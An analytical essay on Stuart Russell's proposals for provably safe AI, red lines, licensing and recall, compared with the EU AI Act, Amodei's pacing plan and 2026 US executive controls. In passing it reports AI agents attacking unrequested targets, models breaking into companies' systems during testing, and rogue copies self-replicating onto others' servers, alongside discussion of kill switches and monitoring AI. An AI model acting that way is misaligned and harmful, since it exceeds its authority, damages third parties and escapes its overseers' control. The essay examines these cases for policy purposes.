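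The result depends on the person's judgement. If the person chose wrongly 40% of the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the machine would gain nothing by deferring. It would also have no reason to defer if it became certain of what people want, even if it was mistaken. A proof about an assistance game therefore depends partly on assumptions about how people behave. Russell's list of problems still to solve included human irrationality, machines that change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and people who want different things. He expects many such machines to cooperate rather than get in one another's way, but said that nobody had yet proved it.

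Formal oracles are a more limited design in which the AI only chooses the next mathematically correct step in solving a problem or proving a theorem. It can choose badly and waste time, but it can't state a false conclusion, because the system permits only valid steps. Russell thinks such systems would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable. He offers them as a third option if the world ever has to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff". But a true answer can still be dangerous. An oracle supplied with enough chemistry could correctly derive a recipe for a nerve agent, so it would still need restrictions on what people ask.

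Russell's third design, well-founded AI, builds systems from parts that engineers understand, combined in ways they also understand. One technique is probabilistic programming, in which a program explicitly represents assumptions about the world and the probability of each possibility. Engineers could then analyse the whole system as they would a nuclear plant. This design would come closest to the practice of the industries he admires, but nobody has built a well-founded system that can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a frontier model.

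Requiring one of these designs by law today would effectively ban the leading general-purpose products. If the law instead required only adequate evidence of safety, developers would be free to find another way to provide it.

### Whether anyone can write the property down

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Russell wrote with 16 co-authors, proposes proving an AI system safe with three components: a mathematical model of the world the system acts on, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded similar work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a related but weaker safeguard. A separate AI with no goals of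 its own would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability is too high.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. A proof that an AI system will not help cause a pandemic would need an accurate model of human biology and behaviour and data about the state of the world, and nobody has either. The objection is strong for open-ended properties such as "do no harm". Red lines partly avoid it because they are narrower, although "never break into a computer" still requires a definition of permission that a computer can check.

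Some neural networks designed for aviation are small enough, and have clear enough specifications, for formal proof. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved several properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between drones, for example that they would not order a turn when the other aircraft was far away. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took as input a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. By contrast, a frontier model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers and takes almost any text as input, and no formula identifies the texts that amount to requests for help with a weapon.

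AI has recently greatly reduced the human labor needed to write formal proofs. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported a formal proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Nobody has to trust the agents, because an independent program checks every step, as in proof-carrying code.

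This removes one of the main practical objections to Russell's program, that proofs are too expensive to write. Developers could now prove far more about the software that contains a model and controls its access to other computers. A team of agents can prove that a system meets a specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification says what they want. Fermat's theorem didn't pose this problem, because it takes one line to state and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries.

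Russell does not dispute the AI companies' point that nobody can give high-confidence guarantees about present models. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety*, quotes him as saying, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving." Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, reports that Amodei likewise acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Russell replies with the parable of the giant birds, in which the regulator refuses to lower its standard to suit the breeders' technology.

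The parable leaves out a middle option, in which a regulator could require established safety practices, including a documented safety case, long before anyone can formally prove that a frontier model will respect a red line. Chambers, a safety engineer, complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of experience in developing safety-critical systems. Evidence from these practices would fall far short of the one-in-100-million standard, but it would be better than what a developer chooses to provide.

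### Certification or pacing

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed a different approach. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

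Amodei's plan would place independent evaluators inside each company, have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. The limits would not stop training, and Amodei compared them to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows every driver without ending the race. According to InternetUA, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the essay.

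Russell rejected the comparison. A new aircraft enters service once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, and if that takes more than a year, "so be it". He compared pacing to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be enough time to finish the tests. Under his rule, the release date depends on when the evidence is ready, and slowing the schedule does not make up for missing evidence.

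Russell and Amodei are closer than this suggests. Russell noted that Amodei also wants models that reach a certain level of capability to be certified as meeting set criteria, which Russell considers much the same as red lines. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models alongside another essay by Amodei. The two still disagree about what should happen when the criteria do not exist or nobody can meet them. Russell would hold the new system back, while Amodei would continue at a slower pace and use the time to study current models, which he calls an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

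Russell's argument about release is stronger, since extra time does not make a system safe unless someone checks the result. Amodei has a good point about research, because nobody has yet written the tests that Russell's certificate would require, and working with existing models is one way to learn how to write them. A government could adopt both ideas by refusing to certify more capable systems while allowing research on the current ones to continue.

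On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell wants. But unlike red lines, which restrict a system's behaviour, these limits apply to its capabilities. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as "adequate".

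The suggested measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by pursuing rewards. By Russell's account, that would make matters worse, because it risks the King Midas problem, in which a capable machine pursues a badly specified reward. A regulator could at most use perplexity to decide when to ask for proof of safety, since a model's skill at predicting text is no evidence that it won't break into other people's computers.

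## Licensing, enforcement and the EU AI Act

Russell wants a new federal agency to oversee AI developers. In his July 2023 testimony, he said that a "prerequisite" for effective regulation is licensing AI providers and registering hardware, software systems and possibly large training runs. He also proposed removing misbehaving systems from the market, requiring providers to be able to shut down a system and all its copies (a termination obligation), and creating an international coordinating body.

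Russell's main argument for an agency is that Congress is too slow to pass a new law each time the technology changes, so someone needs the power to write rules in between. His example was the EU, whose lawmakers had to add a new section to their AI Act because they had drafted it without LLMs in mind. He also thought an agency would bring AI expertise into the government and make it easier for the United States to negotiate with other countries, but Congress has not created one. According to the official record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the job, as long as rules arrived by about 2025 or 2026.

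### One model's path through the system

Suppose a company called Alder wants to build a frontier model. It would first need a licence as a provider. Russell does not specify the requirements, which might include competent staff, secure buildings or enough money to pay for damage. Alder would then register its chips and perhaps its training run, although Russell sets no threshold for a "large-scale" run. The agency would then know what Alder was building and where, but registration would not let it stop the training.

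Even with a licence, Alder could not sell the finished model until it had shown that the model would not cross the red lines. Russell supports testing by third parties, but he does not say who would choose and pay the testers, whether Alder could appeal, whether every update would need new approval, or how long the agency would have to decide. Without a deadline, the agency could keep a product off the market by not deciding.

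Approving models only at release leaves another gap. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during pre-release tests, so a check at release would have come too late. The agency could close this gap by attaching conditions to the provider's licence, such as requiring Alder to test dangerous abilities on machines with no internet connection.

If a copy of an approved model later installs itself on a stranger's server, somebody has to notice and tell the agency. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, pointed out that AI companies had no duty to report such incidents, and Russell agreed that reporting has to come before any recall.

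The termination obligation would then take effect. Alder would need a "demonstrably effective mechanism" for stopping the model, its copies and any active programs they had created. Russell's opening statement in *AI Regulation* names self-replication and breaking into other computers as events that must trigger this kill switch. But these events could put a copy on a stranger's server, where the mechanism would be most likely to fail because Alder would have the most trouble reaching it. Russell also does not say whether one rogue copy would oblige Alder to shut down the model for every customer, including a hospital that relied on it. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, airlines could fly other aircraft, but the hospital might have no substitute for the model.

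After the emergency, the model would come off the market, and Alder might pay a fine. Russell told the senators that a recall should last until the company can demonstrate that the system "will never do that again", which could put the company out of business. He wants companies to fear this, because the threat would push them to spend their own money on understanding their systems, or on redesigning them if they could not understand them. By his estimate, investors were putting about $10 billion a month into AGI start-ups, more than any government agency could spend.

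The threat of automatic removal from the market makes sense for self-replication but not for every red line. Russell applied the same penalty to defaming a real person. If a chatbot gave a billion answers a day and defamed someone in one of them, it would break the rule daily and could not stay on sale. He has since suggested that governments set a separate acceptable risk for each type of harm. That would solve the problem, but a single violation would no longer justify automatic removal.

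If the rogue copy had reached a server abroad, the American agency could not give orders to the server's owner. Russell's international body is meant to help in such cases, but he did not choose a model for it. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites, whereas the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and leaves enforcement to national authorities. Only a body with its own inspectors, like the first, could check a foreign data centre directly. Russell expects states to agree because they all want AI to stay under human control, and he cites the agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That agreement was easier to reach because CFC makers could switch to substitutes.

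### Openly released models

A provider can meet the termination obligation only while it controls its model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Amodei explained at the hearing that a company running a model on its own servers can monitor how it is used, change it or cut off a customer, but can do none of this once the weights are public.

In his December 2023 statement, Russell applied the same rules to open models. If an open model crossed a red line, every copy would have to come off the market. He concluded that each copy must register itself with the regulator and contain termination code that the regulator can activate.

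It is hard to see how this could work on an ordinary computer. The registration and termination code would have to sit in the program that runs the weights, and anyone could avoid it by writing another program. Russell says in the same statement that it is "trivially easy" to remove the safety training from open models. The criminals the shutdown code was meant for would delete it, so only people who obeyed the law would still have it. In practice, a strict regulator would have to forbid the open release of any model covered by the rule.

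Russell had already conceded in July that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible". He recommended the proof-checking hardware as a solution, partly because it would not need "cumbersome and potentially restrictive licensing authorities", even though the same testimony calls licensing a prerequisite. The two positions are compatible if licensing is a temporary measure until such hardware exists. But the signature check that would come first is itself a form of licensing, since someone would have to decide which producers to authorise.

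Liability would be easier to apply, because a court can find the company that published a model even when nobody can find the copies. Russell told the senators that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning label would not excuse the company. But liability applies only after harm occurs, so it lacks the main advantage of Russell's program in cases where the harm is irreversible.

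Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also starts from developers' loss of control over open-weight models, and argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. But the framework that the US government completed in August covers only closed models, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Russell's reasoning suggests the opposite rule, because developers can withdraw only closed models after a mistake.

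### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case against licensing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They classify licensing as nonproliferation, an attempt to limit who can have powerful AI. In their view, such limits become hard to enforce as training gets cheaper, and also leave a few companies in control of a technology everyone depends on, so a flaw in one approved model could affect thousands of products at once. They prefer resilience, strengthening society's defences so that no single failure is catastrophic.

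They also doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety in isolation. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence outside the model, for example in email filters. This is a good objection to a red line against advice on weapons, where the user's intent is also hidden. It is a weaker objection to a ban on self-replication or unauthorised break-ins, because the system itself commits those acts. The 2026 break-ins also weaken the argument from slow adoption, because those models did damage before they had any customers. Better defences would still have helped, and a government can invest in them while also licensing developers.

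Licensing may also protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions of dollars in sales and start-ups cannot. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that control of AI by one, two or three corporations would be "the true nightmare". Blumenthal, who favoured licensing, warned that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate. He proposed letting citizens sue AI companies directly as a check, and the witnesses nodded.

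In reply to objections about cost, Russell said that licences need not be onerous. A restaurant in the United States needs about ten permits and must train every employee, he said, yet about 50,000 new ones open each year. The comparison works for registration and a basic provider's licence, which might involve little more than forms and an inspection, but not for the proof of safety, which is the expensive part of his program. Restaurant inspectors check things they can measure against a known standard, such as the temperature of a refrigerator, and no restaurant has to prove that it will never poison anyone.

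Russell also denies that regulation stifles innovation, because an AI system that harms people "is simply not good AI". That is true of harmful systems, but a licensing agency would also delay systems that turn out to be harmless, which is a disadvantage. His better answer to the worry about incumbents is the proof-checking hardware, which would treat a student's program and a giant company's program alike if both carried valid proofs, but this hardware is the part of his plan furthest from existing.

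A third complaint is that regulators do not know enough to judge whether a model is safe. Amodei said at the hearing that without good ways to measure danger, regulation would be "a rubber stamp". Russell's rule partly avoids this problem by making the developer produce the evidence, since finding a flaw in a safety argument is easier than constructing the argument. Even so, an agency that could not recognise a bad argument would give unsafe models official approval.

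In the United States, courts might treat model weights as speech, and the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections either way. Russell's 2023 proposals do not discuss this. His red lines would be easier to defend in court than a general power to refuse a licence, because a ban on breaking into computers has nothing to do with the opinions a model expresses.

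### Russell and the EU AI Act

Russell told the Senate in 2023 that he had given "extensive analysis" to the team that first drafted the EU AI Act, advised members of the European Parliament, and spoken in committees several times. He also worked with EU officials on the definition of AI. Blumenthal credited Russell's publications and testimony with shaping the Act, but neither man linked Russell to a particular clause.

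The drafters' hardest problem was how to regulate a system with no single purpose, a problem also at the centre of Russell's program. The European Commission's 2021 draft classified AI by its intended use, which left general-purpose models largely outside its scope. *Time* magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported that OpenAI had urged officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for these models to be self-regulated through codes of conduct. The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, nevertheless places binding duties on the models' providers.

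Since February 2025, the Act has banned social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions. Nearly all of these bans are red lines on how people use AI, and none forbids an AI system to copy itself or break into a computer.

The Act comes closer to Russell's position on disclosure. He asked the Senate for "an absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. From August 2026, the Act requires providers to design their systems so that people are told when they are dealing with a machine. The right is not absolute because the requirement doesn't apply where this is obvious or in some police work.

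The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, secure it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

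In Europe, Alder would have to report the rogue copy, obey a recall and, in effect, register its model, but it would not need permission to release it. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign it must assess risks including loss of control, and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the company does not have to wait for anyone to accept it.

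In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI. The start would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses in areas such as hiring, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. One of the Commission's main reasons was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Russell's program is also short of usable criteria, but he would respond by delaying the products.

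### American controls in 2026

In 2026 the United States came closer to licensing than the EU did, though it had no licensing law. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and developers could volunteer a model for assessment (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

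Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described this as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, but the action removed both models from public access until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. In early July the administration gave what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

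Critics on both the left and the right have called this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary" regime of licensing and preapproval. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August. In October, he wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who may see it. Their description is fair because, although no statute obliges a company to submit its model, a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to refuse.

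These events support Russell on one point, that a government can hold back a frontier model without destroying the industry. But American officials measure how well a model can hack, while Russell's behavioural red line concerns whether it will break into computers when it should not. A highly capable model might be well controlled, and a weaker one that scores below the threshold might still copy itself or help someone make a virus.

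The larger difference is secrecy. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had completed the framework in August but not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration refused to hand over key documents, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. If the government published a safety standard, Alder could read the requirements before it paid for training, test its own model and cite the text to challenge a refusal. Outsiders could check whether officials had treated two rivals alike. The government could publish thresholds, deadlines and rights of appeal while withholding the test questions that need to stay secret, especially those on weapons.

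Secrecy also strengthens the familiar objections to licensing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that only big companies had read the rules and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on its models' output. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described a scenario in which officials give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It still recommended that Congress let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review.

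Others complain that the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it sets up the framework for a workable system but does not make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. An act of Congress could meet both complaints by making review compulsory and setting limits on the officials who carry it out.

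Russell's proposal for an agency with its own rule-making power is closer to that than to the present arrangement, but he did not say how independent the agency should be. The experience of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre suggests he should have specified this. The centre is supposed to be independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.
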